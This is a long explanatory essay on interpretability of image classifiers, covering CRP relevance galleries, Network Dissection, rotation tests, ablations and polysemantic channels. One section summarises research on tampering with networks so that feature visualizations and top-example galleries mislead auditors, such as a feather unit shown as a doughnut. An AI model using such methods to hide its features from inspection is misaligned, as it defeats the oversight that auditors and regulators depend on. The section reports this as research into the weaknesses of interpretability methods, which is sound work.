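The most convincing comparison is between two channels in the first layer of a ResNet trained on bird photographs. The examples chosen by activation were strongly green for both channel 55 and channel 38, which made the channels look like duplicates. But channel 55's examples were yellow when they were chosen by relevance. In a picture with both colours, channel 38's relevance was highest on a green patch, and channel 55's was highest on a bird's yellow feathers.

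Both channels are in the first layer, so Achtibat and colleagues could check the comparison against the filters' weights, which apply directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Both filters have large positive weights for green, but channel 38 also has strongly negative weights for red, and channel 55 has negative weights for blue. For patches of uniform colour, adding red to green sharply reduced the computed activation of channel 38 but hardly affected that of channel 55. Yellow light is a mixture of red and green, so channel 55 responds to yellow as well as green.

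Both galleries were accurate, since green activates channel 55 most and the bird classifier uses the channel most for yellow. But someone who saw only the RelMax gallery would probably name the channel "yellow" and be surprised to find it active on a leaf. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both sets because they offer different perspectives on a channel.

In deeper layers it is harder to tell which gallery is better. For channel 323 in a late layer of VGG-16, three of the four scoring methods produced pictures with a maritime theme, but ActMax with the maximum rule mostly produced the legs of long-haired dogs. For channel 126, three methods produced bow ties and neckties, while ActMax with the sum rule produced round shapes and orange things. Achtibat and colleagues explain both exceptions by the size of the object. Water covers much of a picture, so ranking by the single highest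 activation can select outliers, and a bow tie is small, so ranking by the sum of activations can do the same.

They call the dog legs spurious, partly because the channel was most relevant on average for categories such as coral reefs, scuba divers and tiger sharks. That ranking also uses relevance, so it isn't independent evidence for RelMax. The dog legs did produce the channel's highest activations at a single position. This may be an accident, or the channel may respond to a texture that wet fur and water share, or to two separate things.

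RelMax may also lead people to choose names that are too narrow. For channel 245, it selected the keys of pianos and xylophones, while ActMax with the maximum rule selected dogs with bright fur. Achtibat and colleagues point out that both contain contrasts of light and dark. "Keys" describes the objects for which the contrast was useful, but someone who gave the channel that name would have no reason to expect it to respond to a dog. RelMax associated another channel with written characters, where ActMax had shown thin white lines in general.

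Achtibat and colleagues measured how much each channel's ActMax and RelMax example sets changed when they switched between the sum and the maximum. They did this for every convolutional layer of VGG-16, with sets of 8 and 32 pictures. The RelMax sets generally changed less. In the lower layers, the overlap was small for both methods, because so many patches contain something like a red stripe that two rankings rarely choose the same ones. The ActMax and RelMax sets also differed considerably from each other. Even under the sum rule, where they were most alike, their average overlap was below 0.3 (identical sets would score 1).

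This comparison measures stability, not correctness. A method that always chose the first eight pictures in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the channel. Stability still matters, because a channel's name is hard to defend if it changes with an arbitrary setting. But showing that RelMax examples are more accurate would require using them to predict how the channel responds to new pictures.

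### The middle of the range

A gallery shows only the top of a ranking. Suppose someone knows which inputs activate a neuron most and least, and the two activation values. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove in *Don't trust your eyes* that, for neural networks in general, this isn't enough to guarantee a correct prediction of even whether a new input's activation will be closer to the top or the bottom of the range, because other functions have the same extremes but behave differently in between.

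The proof concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, so it doesn't show that the channels of trained networks are this erratic. Geirhos and colleagues find that prediction becomes possible if the activation can change only slowly as the input changes. A gallery of a dozen photographs also contains more information than a single maximum, but the photographs all come from the same end of the ranking. The assumption that the channel responds to weaker versions of the same thing therefore needs other evidence.

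This objection applies only partly to RelMax, because its examples don't need to have the highest activations. This is how RelMax found the yellow feathers for channel 55. But its examples still come from the top of a relevance ranking, and in most predictions a given channel is much less relevant. Adding some pictures from the middle of the ranking would let readers check whether the channel's name still fits.

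### The choice of dataset

The examples also depend on which pictures are available. The clearest evidence of this effect comes from text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels were about people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each dataset alone would have suggested a clear but different name for the neuron.

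Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers examined the top ten sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen neurons, mixed in with sets of ten random sentences, without knowing which were which. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron sets, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. Across four collections of text, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

They also tried random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons, and both annotators found patterns in 27 of the 33 sets of examples. Since random directions produce sets that look just as coherent, a coherent set is poor evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this largely to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space, so the sentences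 furthest along any direction within one region are likely to resemble one another.

BERT's last layer is quite different from a convolutional channel, so the effect may not be as strong in image classifiers, but a milder version appears in the CRP paper. When Achtibat and colleagues selected examples for two channels of the bird classifier from bird photographs alone, they often got whole birds of the same species. These birds had several features in common, so a non-ornithologist would find it hard to tell which feature mattered. After they added pictures from ImageNet, one channel was much easier to recognise as "red spot" and the other as a texture of dots about three pixels wide.

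They present this as a way to make examples clearer, and it is a good one. It also shows that the objection applies to RelMax, because the apparent meaning of these RelMax galleries changed with the dataset. If a classifier will only be used on birds, examples from bird photographs may describe its use of a channel well enough. The risk is greater when it is used on other kinds of picture, as with the car detector that mistook a roof window for a vehicle. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

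### Networks altered to mislead

If example images leave so much of a channel's behaviour undetermined, someone could alter a network to make its examples misleading. A company might do this to hide an unwanted feature from a regulator.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a network can be altered to make its synthetic visualizations misleading. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a doughnut. A small added classifier detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image, and the circuit passes on the "feather" signal for photographs and the "doughnut" signal for synthetic images. When they scrambled the visualizations of a network's entire last layer in this way, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

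Anyone who inspected the network's architecture would see the extra parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoid adding parts by retraining the existing weights. Their method changes a neuron's response mainly on the unnatural images that the visualization procedure passes through between noise and the finished picture. The procedure then produces an image the attacker chose, while the network's performance stays largely the same.

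Neither attack is much use against CRP's galleries, because both aim to preserve the network's response to real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem with synthetic images in an unaltered network, which is another reason to prefer real pictures. In roughly the first two thirds of the network's layers, activations for a visualization of a category differed from those for photographs of that category about as much as activations for photographs of unrelated categories did.

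The selection of real pictures can be manipulated too. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained a network to keep its outputs the same while pushing the activations for each channel's original top pictures towards zero. In a demonstration on one layer, other pictures replaced all the originals, and accuracy fell by less than half a percent. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) later changed the real and synthetic examples at the same time.

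It's debatable whether this counts as deception. If a channel no longer responds to its old top pictures, the new gallery is correct to leave them out. Bareeva and colleagues similarly say the 2024 attack may have changed the network's mechanism and not only its explanation. But Nanfack and colleagues report that in one layer the overall ranking of pictures changed relatively little. The top examples can therefore change completely while most of the channel's behaviour stays the same, which is the weakness of looking only at the top examples.

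RelMax does not reliably protect against these attacks, even though they target activations. Under the basic LRP rule, a neuron with an activation of zero receives no relevance, so pictures whose activations an attacker pushes to zero also drop out of the RelMax gallery. If the attacker instead raises the activations for some irrelevant pictures, RelMax might exclude them, provided the extra activation does not affect the later layers. But an attacker could also target relevance directly. Nanfack and colleagues note that researchers had already retrained networks to change their heat maps while preserving accuracy.

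All of this requires someone able and motivated to retrain the network, so it matters a good deal to an outside auditor but much less to researchers studying a network they trained themselves.

### Channels that respond to an absence

Some channels are most active when something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to a picture lowers the neuron's activation. This can happen when a neuron has a positive connection to a detector for one feature and a negative connection to a detector for another. Its activation is then highest when the first feature is present and the second is absent, but its top examples can show only the first.

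To test how common this is, the researchers took the 100 pictures that most strongly activated each channel in the final layer of several ImageNet classifiers and inserted a small patch into a corner of each picture. For VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with patches that had produced the channel's lowest activations elsewhere. The random patches are a control, showing that merely disturbing the picture has little effect. For a ResNet, the average similarly fell from 0.18 to 0.16 with random patches and to 0.03 with the suppressing ones.

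Channel 55 of the bird classifier is a simple example of this. Its weights for blue are negative, so blue light lowers its activation, and the lack of blue is part of what it detects. A reader would not guess this from a gallery of green or yellow patches. One can see it in the first layer's weights, but the weights in deeper layers apply to other channels and are much harder to interpret.

RelMax doesn't solve the problem. Hesse and colleagues observe that methods that look for high activation or positive relevance are naturally suited to concepts that are present. The bottom of the RelMax ranking doesn't help much either, because it contains pictures in which the channel was active and lowered the output. If something in a picture suppresses the channel completely, the ReLU sets the channel's activation to zero, so its relevance is also zero. RelMax then can't distinguish that picture from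 one that simply lacks the channel's feature.

Hesse and colleagues' proposed remedy is to rank pictures by the channel's value before the ReLU and show the lowest ones next to the highest. They did this for ResNet channels that were important for particular categories. One channel's highest-ranked patches showed features of Border Collies, and its lowest-ranked patches showed features of Leonbergers, a much larger long-haired breed. They describe this as a recurring pattern, although their evidence is a qualitative look at selected channels. A reader who saw only the highest-ranked patches would probably call the channel "Border Collie" and have no reason to expect that a Leonberger elsewhere in the picture could lower its activation.

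## Evidence on whether single channels match single concepts

Even if example images showed perfectly what a channel responds to, that might be nothing a person would call a concept, or it might be a concept that twenty other channels respond to as well. CRP assumes that one channel carries one concept, which is the second premise of the argument. People who accept it may have any of these claims in mind:

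- Some channels in a trained network match a concept.
- Most channels match a concept.
- Channels match concepts better than arbitrary directions (weighted combinations of a layer's channels) do.

A layer of 512 channels could contain 30 excellent detectors of dogs, wheels and faces, and 482 channels that match nothing a person could name. Or every channel could match a concept, but only because nearly every direction does. An explanation built on channels would then be no better than countless others built on different directions. There is no mathematical reason for a channel to be more meaningful than any other direction. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for anything that turns an input into a single number, including neurons, channels and directions.

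CRP ranks all the channels in a layer by relevance and shows the top ones, so those channels must each match a concept. Evidence that a few channels in the layer do so is not enough. There must also be a reason to divide relevance among channels rather than some other set of directions.

### How Network Dissection scores a channel

Early researchers mostly judged by eye whether a channel matched a concept. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to measure it. They combined several collections of labelled pictures into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the pictures are labelled pixel by pixel. Their method treats each channel as an outline of a concept and measures how accurate that outline is.

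1. Run every picture through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge the channel's coarse grid to the size of the picture, filling in the values between grid points. The pixels above the threshold form the channel's active region.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are in the active region and also carry the concept's label. Divide by the number of pixels that meet at least one of these two conditions. Both counts run over the whole dataset.
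5. Take the concept with the highest score. If the score is above 0.04, count the channel as a detector of that concept.

Suppose a channel's active regions cover 1,000 pixels, the "lamp" label covers 3,000, and 200 pixels are in both. The score is 200 / 3,800, or about 5%, so the channel counts as a lamp detector even though 800 of its 1,000 active pixels fall outside that label.

That makes the cut-off look very lenient, but the highest possible score is also low. A channel's active region covers only 0.5% of positions, so if a concept covers 5%, a channel whose active region lies entirely inside it can score only about 10%. A low score may therefore mean that the channel responds to many other things, or only that it picks out a small part of a common concept.

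The last step is the bigger problem for testing the second premise. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a channel might detect several concepts, but they keep only the best match, so the method can't identify a channel with two unrelated functions. The best match also depends on the threshold. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same method, describes one channel that matched paintings and another that matched horses. With a looser threshold, the best match for both was the colour brown.

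The method can also miss good detectors. It finds only concepts in Broden, which doesn't include, for instance, the corner of a room. A channel that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would score poorly on "chair".

### How many channels match

The researchers used paid raters to check Network Dissection's labels for channels in AlexNet, an early convolutional network that they had trained to recognise places. Raters first looked at the image patches that activated each channel most and wrote short phrases to describe the channel. The researchers called a channel interpretable if raters then accepted the phrase as a valid description. For those channels, raters also judged whether Network Dissection's label described most of fifteen top patches.

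| AlexNet layer | Channels with an accepted description | Share of these whose Network Dissection label raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% |

In the last of these layers, people could describe about three quarters of the channels. The automatic label was acceptable for roughly 138 channels, or just over half of the layer. In the first layer, it was acceptable for only about 21 of 96. The claim that most channels match a concept therefore holds for the last convolutional layer of this network, if a match only requires a phrase that fits the pictures that activate the channel most strongly. Such a phrase may not fit the channel's weaker responses (see the previous section).

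Bau and colleagues found the most distinct concepts in a ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains several objects and detecting them helps to identify it. Most of CRP's examples use networks trained on ImageNet, so results from scene networks may overstate how many concepts those networks contain.

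The most detailed published counts are for a scene network with the VGG-16 architecture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a slightly different procedure, with a threshold at the top 1% of positions and a separate program to outline 1,825 concepts. The 512 channels of the last convolutional layer matched 93 different concepts: 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Some concepts, such as "airplane" and "head", were each matched by several channels.

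Channel 150 became an airplane detector during training, although the training labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane". Its overlap with airplanes was 9.0%. The researchers tested it on ImageNet photographs, which the network had never been trained on, by guessing "airplane" whenever the channel's highest activation exceeded a fixed value. This method was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The test is better evidence than a gallery because it covers pictures from the channel's whole range. It shows that some channels match a concept fairly well, although this one still got about one picture in seven wrong.

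### Rotating the layer

To test whether channels match concepts better than arbitrary directions do, Bau and colleagues scored arbitrary directions by rotating a layer's activations. The activations at one position in a picture are a list of numbers, one per channel, that can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Rotating the axes gives the same point new coordinates. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns two channels' activations of 3 and 1 into about 2.8 and −1.4. Each new number mixes both channels, but the rotation loses no information, because rotating back recovers 3 and 1.

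The researchers applied a random rotation to all 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and scored the 256 new directions the same way as the channels. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%. If concepts lay along most directions, the rotation would have replaced some concepts with others and left their number about the same. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two more AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number fell in both.

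A network doesn't need its channels to line up with concepts to classify well. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's upper layers twice, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. Training tends to produce the alignment, but some training choices can weaken it. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, noticeably reduced the number of concepts that single channels matched. The researchers suspect that it lets training rotate the axes more easily. Some of the networks in the CRP paper use batch normalization.

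The rotation test is good evidence that channels match labelled concepts better than random directions do, but weaker evidence that most channels match a labelled concept. Even if only 50 of a layer's 256 channels were detectors, a random rotation would mix each of them with hundreds of other channels and destroy most of the matches. The test also compares channels only with random directions, and a direction chosen to fit a particular concept might fit it better than any single channel.

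### Why random directions looked just as good

Four years earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had concluded the opposite, that meaning was in the space of activations as a whole and not in individual neurons. In a network that recognises handwritten digits and in AlexNet, they collected the images that most strongly activated individual neurons and those that scored highest along random directions in activation space. Both kinds of set looked coherent. One random direction, for instance, selected digits with a loop at the lower left.

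The two conclusions conflict, but the observations behind them may be compatible because they come from different methods. Szegedy and colleagues judged the top pictures by eye, while the rotation test measured overlap with labels across a whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues found a case in which the two methods gave different results. After a rotation, the direction that best matched "head" had top pictures that looked highly consistent, but it overlapped less with labelled heads than the best single channel did.

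Szegedy and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that channels are no better than random directions. But like the BERT study described earlier, it shows that a coherent gallery proves little. This is a problem for CRP because its users usually decide what a channel means by looking at its gallery.

### Whether selective channels matter

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Ari Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's class selectivity, meaning how strongly it favours one category, was a poor guide to how much the network's overall accuracy fell when they switched neurons off. They warned that studying highly selective neurons could be misleading. To measure selectivity, they took a neuron's average activation for the category that activates it most and its average for all the others, then divided the difference by the sum. A neuron that averages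 6 for bedrooms and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, came to a similar view by measuring how independent a unit's responses are of those of the other units in its layer, which requires no category labels. Interpretable units scored highly on independence and were not critical to the network's performance on new pictures.

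But a small drop in overall accuracy can hide large drops in individual categories. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off an AlexNet channel that responded to beds. Accuracy across 365 kinds of place fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point drop in one of 365 categories lowers the average by only about 0.06 points.

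More than half of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category when removed. Some of these drops are probably due to chance, because the worst of 365 results will look bad even if a channel does little. But the affected categories usually made sense. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy by 50 points for waterfalls, and also hurt recognition of fountains and hot springs.

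Zhou and colleagues confirmed that highly selective channels matter less for overall accuracy, but found that they matter more for the category most affected when they are removed. Morcos and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with selective channels each helping to classify a few categories. It also doesn't bear directly on whether channels match concepts, because a category is not the same as a concept. A perfect bed detector would respond to bedrooms, hostels and hotel rooms, so it might not be very selective for any of them.

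In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed individual channels from the VGG-16 scene network and measured how accurately it could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. Guessing would give 50%. For ski resorts, the four channels whose individual removal lowered accuracy most matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Channels switched off in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
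|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important channels for each category reduced accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. The researchers chose the channels using training pictures and measured the effect on different ones, so chance in the selection is less of a concern. Channels that were important for many categories also tended to match concepts better.

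These results make it unlikely that the network ignores the channels that match concepts. They support CRP's general idea of explaining a classification through a limited number of channels, but they don't show that each channel carries only one concept. Removing the "snow" channel would hurt the recognition of ski resorts whether the channel responded to snow alone or to both snow and white walls.

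### Testing people on newer models

The networks in these experiments are about a decade old or older. Larger models might be easier to interpret, because a network with more channels has less need to store several features in each. They might also learn more human-like features from larger datasets. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with over 1,900 online participants and 767 units from nine models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million.

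Participants saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. With synthetic visualizations they did worse. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored no higher than GoogLeNet and possibly somewhat lower.

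In this first version, the two test pictures came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two models, using less extreme test pictures but the same examples. Accuracy dropped sharply even with pictures at the 99th percentile of activation, where only 1% of pictures activate the unit more. With synthetic examples, accuracy fell almost to chance. The units people had understood best in the easy version didn't reliably remain the best understood.

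Some decline is expected because the two test pictures differ less. But if a unit carried one concept and its examples conveyed that concept, people should still be able to recognise a slightly weaker instance. One possible explanation is that the pictures that activate the unit most strongly form a separate group with its own meaning. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for such a group and found that activations tapered off smoothly.

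Participants could also reach an 80% success rate without each unit matching a single concept. If half of a unit's examples showed dogs and half showed bottles, a participant could correctly choose a picture of a bottle. The researchers did not test random directions for comparison. They assume that features line up with single units, and point out that other arrangements remain possible even though people performed better than chance.

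Zimmermann and colleagues found that scale doesn't help people understand the average unit, while Network Dissection found more concepts in deeper and wider networks. Both findings can be true, because a larger network can contain more good detectors without containing a larger proportion of them. Network Dissection counts the distinct concepts in a layer, and Zhou and colleagues admit that this may favour large networks. When they tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they found many more concepts, though widening it further added few.

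Tests with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would cost about 25,000 US dollars. They released their data so that researchers could build automated measures that agree with human judgement. In their own first attempts, in the 2023 paper, they expected units to be easier to understand if they responded to a small area of a picture or to only a few pictures, but neither property predicted how well people did. They later developed an automated measure that agrees with human judgement.

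### Concepts that several channels share

All of these tests score units one at a time, so they can't detect a concept that is represented by a group of channels. Zhou and colleagues list this among the limits of Network Dissection. In *Net2Vec* (2018), Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi studied combinations of filters and found that many concepts need more than one filter. This is consistent with the rotation test, because a channel can match "dog" better than a random direction does while a carefully weighted combination of channels matches it better still.

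In the CRP paper, Achtibat and colleagues asked whether four channels from the "button" cluster described earlier (filters 7, 94, 357 and 446) encoded one concept together, duplicated each other, or helped the network tell similar categories apart.

The relevance scores favoured the last explanation, since the round-button filters (7 and 94) and the keyboard-layout filter (357) received relevance of opposite signs.

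Whether this counts against the second premise depends on how finely one divides concepts. If the concept is "button", it is spread over at least four channels, and no single channel's relevance represents it. Adding the four scores wouldn't help much. If they were 3, 2, −4 and 0 for a remote control, the total would be 1, which would make buttons look almost irrelevant even though their channels contributed strongly both for and against the prediction.

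The premise that single channels match single concepts holds better if the concepts are "round button" and "keyboard layout" instead, but two channels still share "round button". The names also have to be precise enough to distinguish the two concepts. If someone labelled all four channels "buttons", the explanation would show buttons counting both for and against the same answer.

The watermark on the photograph of a safe is a clearer case of channels sharing a concept, because the most relevant channels all seemed to respond to white strokes. They may differ in ways their example pictures don't reveal, as the button channels did. But anyone who looked at only one of them would underestimate how much the network had used the watermark.

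### Selectivity measures from 2026

Researchers are still looking for neurons that respond to a single concept. Neuroscientists call such a neuron a "grandmother cell", after the idea that one cell might respond only to one's grandmother. Two 2026 studies searched for such neurons in TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. Both used records from a hospital emergency department and treated patients' diagnostic codes, such as "heart failure", as concepts.

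*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) gives each pair of neuron and concept two scores. Saliency measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much information the neuron's activation provides about whether the concept is present. Selectivity is the saliency for that concept divided by the neuron's total saliency for all concepts. If a neuron has a saliency of 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for each of two other diagnoses, its selectivity for heart failure is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

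The selectivity measure distinguishes how strongly a neuron is associated with a concept from whether it is also associated with others, which Network Dissection's best-match rule does not. But the result depends on the list of concepts, and a short list can make a neuron look specialised. If the researchers added 100 diagnoses with a saliency of 0.01 each, the same neuron's selectivity would fall to 0.2.

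Fewer than 1% of TabPFN's neurons were significantly salient and selective for a specific concept. We can't compare this directly with the half of AlexNet's channels that received an acceptable label, because the TabPFN test was much stricter. A neuron had to do better than chance on both salience and selectivity, after a correction for the large number of neuron-concept pairs tested, while Network Dissection only requires a channel's best match to pass a fixed cut-off.

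*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, defined saliency by rank. A neuron scores highly for a concept if few other neurons are as strongly associated with that concept. The paper reports that some neuron-concept pairs reached the maximum saliency, but this doesn't show that the associations are strong, because whichever neuron ranks first for a concept gets the maximum, however weak its association.

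Selectivity is more informative. Its highest value was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations. The best pairs were statistically significant in only two of the four prediction tasks. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cells, only neurons with a moderate preference.

TabPFN is a transformer that works with tables, so these figures are weak evidence of how many channels in an image classifier match a concept. They do show how much the answer can depend on the method. In the earlier paper, the best pairs involved congenital malformations and transport accidents. Neither is among the leading concepts in *ConceptTracer*, which include heart failure, obesity and depressive episodes. For *ConceptTracer*, Knauer and colleagues used a newer version of TabPFN, a different definition of saliency and a filter that removed rare diagnoses, and any of these changes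 could explain the difference.

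## Channels that respond to several unrelated things

Achtibat and colleagues assume that each channel carries one concept. Their own paper includes an exception, channel 350 in VGG-16's second-to-last convolutional layer (features.26 in the software).

The pictures that activate channel 350 most strongly show brightly coloured cars, and fruit and vegetables with a coarse surface pattern. Eight of the ten categories with the highest average activation are road vehicles, such as ambulances, fire trucks and pickups, and the other two are bananas and artichokes. In the RelMax examples, by contrast, the channel is most relevant for alligators, limousines and crocodiles, which share a grey colour. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network uses the channel's response to coarse patterns mainly to recognise reptiles. Bananas and artichokes have a structure similar to reptile scales, but their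 colours are too strong.

Single pictures show the same difference. The relevance shares mentioned earlier for an alligator (5.1%) and an ambulance (0.8%) are both for channel 350. The channel ranks second in its layer for the alligator but only 27th for the ambulance, even though the ambulance picture activates it most. Achtibat and colleagues say it made no significant contribution to the ambulance classification. That may understate its role, because the average share among the layer's 512 channels is only about 0.2%.

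In one place they call the channel polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, in this case cars and coarse patterns. Elsewhere they write that the concept "seems to be centered around texture and the color gray", which comes close to treating it as one concept. This second description fits the pictures in which the network relies on the channel, but not the ones that activate it most, because those include fire trucks, which are rarely grey or scaly.

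### What counts as unrelated

A channel is polysemantic if it responds to at least two kinds of thing, each of which can activate it without the other, and no single property that they share explains both responses. A channel can respond to many kinds of object without being polysemantic if one shared property explains its responses. A list joined by "or" doesn't count as a single property, because otherwise every channel would have one. A real shared property also lets us predict how the channel will respond to something new.

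| Kind of channel | What activates it | What to expect from something new |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic | Digital clocks and cauliflowers | The two known things give no guidance about a third |
| Multifaceted | Red, green and sliced apples | A peeled apple should activate it |
| Broad | Clocks, balls and other round things | A coin should activate it |
| Single but nameless | Pictures with something in common that people can recognise but not describe | Pictures that people judge to belong should activate it |

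The new pictures have to show a kind of object that the gallery lacks. Someone could correctly predict the response to another clock or cauliflower by matching it to the examples, without knowing of any property that connects clocks and cauliflowers.

Channel 209 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer looks broad by this standard. The network uses it most for thimbles, limpkins (a speckled wading bird) and chain mail. The examples for all three categories contain a regular texture of dots, though the categories themselves seem unrelated. If the channel detects this texture, a golf ball should activate it too.

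In an explanation for a picture of a koala, Achtibat and colleagues found four relevant channels on the animal's face whose function they could not work out, and a fifth that seemed to represent a "specific tapered form" with no clear connection to koalas. They list several possible reasons why a channel might be hard to interpret, including a very abstract concept, polysemanticity and a poor choice of example pictures, so confusing examples don't show that a channel is polysemantic.

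In other cases, whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on what the observer knows. Researchers have found neurons that respond to a photograph of a thing, a cartoon of it or just its written name. Most people would say that such a neuron responds to one concept, but someone who couldn't read would have good reason to call it polysemantic, because the photograph and the written name have no visual property in common.

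Is there a definition that doesn't depend on the observer? Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three ways to define a feature, their term for what a neuron or direction represents:

- A feature could be any function of the input. A mixture of "cat" and "car" would then be as good a feature as "cat", and no channel would be polysemantic.
- A feature could be a property that people understand. This would exclude anything a network discovered before people did, such as a chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold.
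- A feature could be a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. "Cat" and "car" would be two features if larger networks gave each its own neuron.

Elhage and colleagues mostly have the last definition in mind, although they admit that it is slightly circular. Under this definition, whether a channel is polysemantic depends on what larger networks do rather than on an observer's judgment. If larger networks had separate neurons for red and green apples, an ordinary apple channel would count as polysemantic.

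Two groups have proposed measures for existing networks. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, start with channels that are relevant to at least two categories. Such a channel might respond to one thing that the categories share, as with several breeds of dog, or to a different thing in each. To tell these two cases apart, they record how much each channel in the layer below contributes to the channel's activation, averaged over the pictures in each category. They compare the two lists of contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same proportions and 0 for lists with no overlap. If the contributions from three lower channels were 3, 1 and 0 for clocks and 0, 1 and 3 for cauliflowers, the similarity would be 0.1.

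They count a channel as polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5. Their main example, channel 1660 of a ResNet-50, responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Its similarity is 0.47, so even this fairly obvious case only narrowly qualifies. They chose settings that gave reasonable results and agreed with prior knowledge, so human judgement still influences the classification.

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) treat polysemanticity as a matter of degree. They take the 100 pictures that activate a channel most, crop them to the important part and use CLIP to measure how much the crops differ. They then divide the crops into two groups and compare the average distance between the groups with the average distance within them. A large gap suggests two meanings. One channel's examples divided into lipsticks and boars. Another's divided into white spots on dark round objects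 and white spots on bird wings, which many people would call a single concept.

The two measures could disagree about a multifaceted channel. Whole and sliced apples may activate it through different lower channels, one set for shiny red skin and another for pale flesh, so the first measure could classify it as polysemantic. CLIP would probably place the two kinds of picture closer together, because it learned from pictures paired with text, and people use the word "apple" for both. Human vocabulary therefore probably affects the second measure too.

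The choice of vocabulary hardly matters for a channel that responds to clocks and cauliflowers, because any ordinary description that covers both also covers a great many other things. It matters more for white spots or channel 350, where it is more useful to ask whether a proposed name would lead a reader to expect the wrong responses. "Car" would mislead a reader about channel 350, which also responds to alligators.

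### Why one channel has several meanings

The best-known explanation is superposition. A layer may be more useful if it stores more features than it has neurons, which it can do by giving the features overlapping directions.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons but the network could use three features: wheels, scales and petals. Each is either present in a picture (1) or absent (0). The layer can give them directions that point to the corners of a triangle:

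- wheels: (1, 0)
- scales: (−0.5, 0.87)
- petals: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. To recover a feature, the network multiplies each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and sets the result to zero if it is negative.

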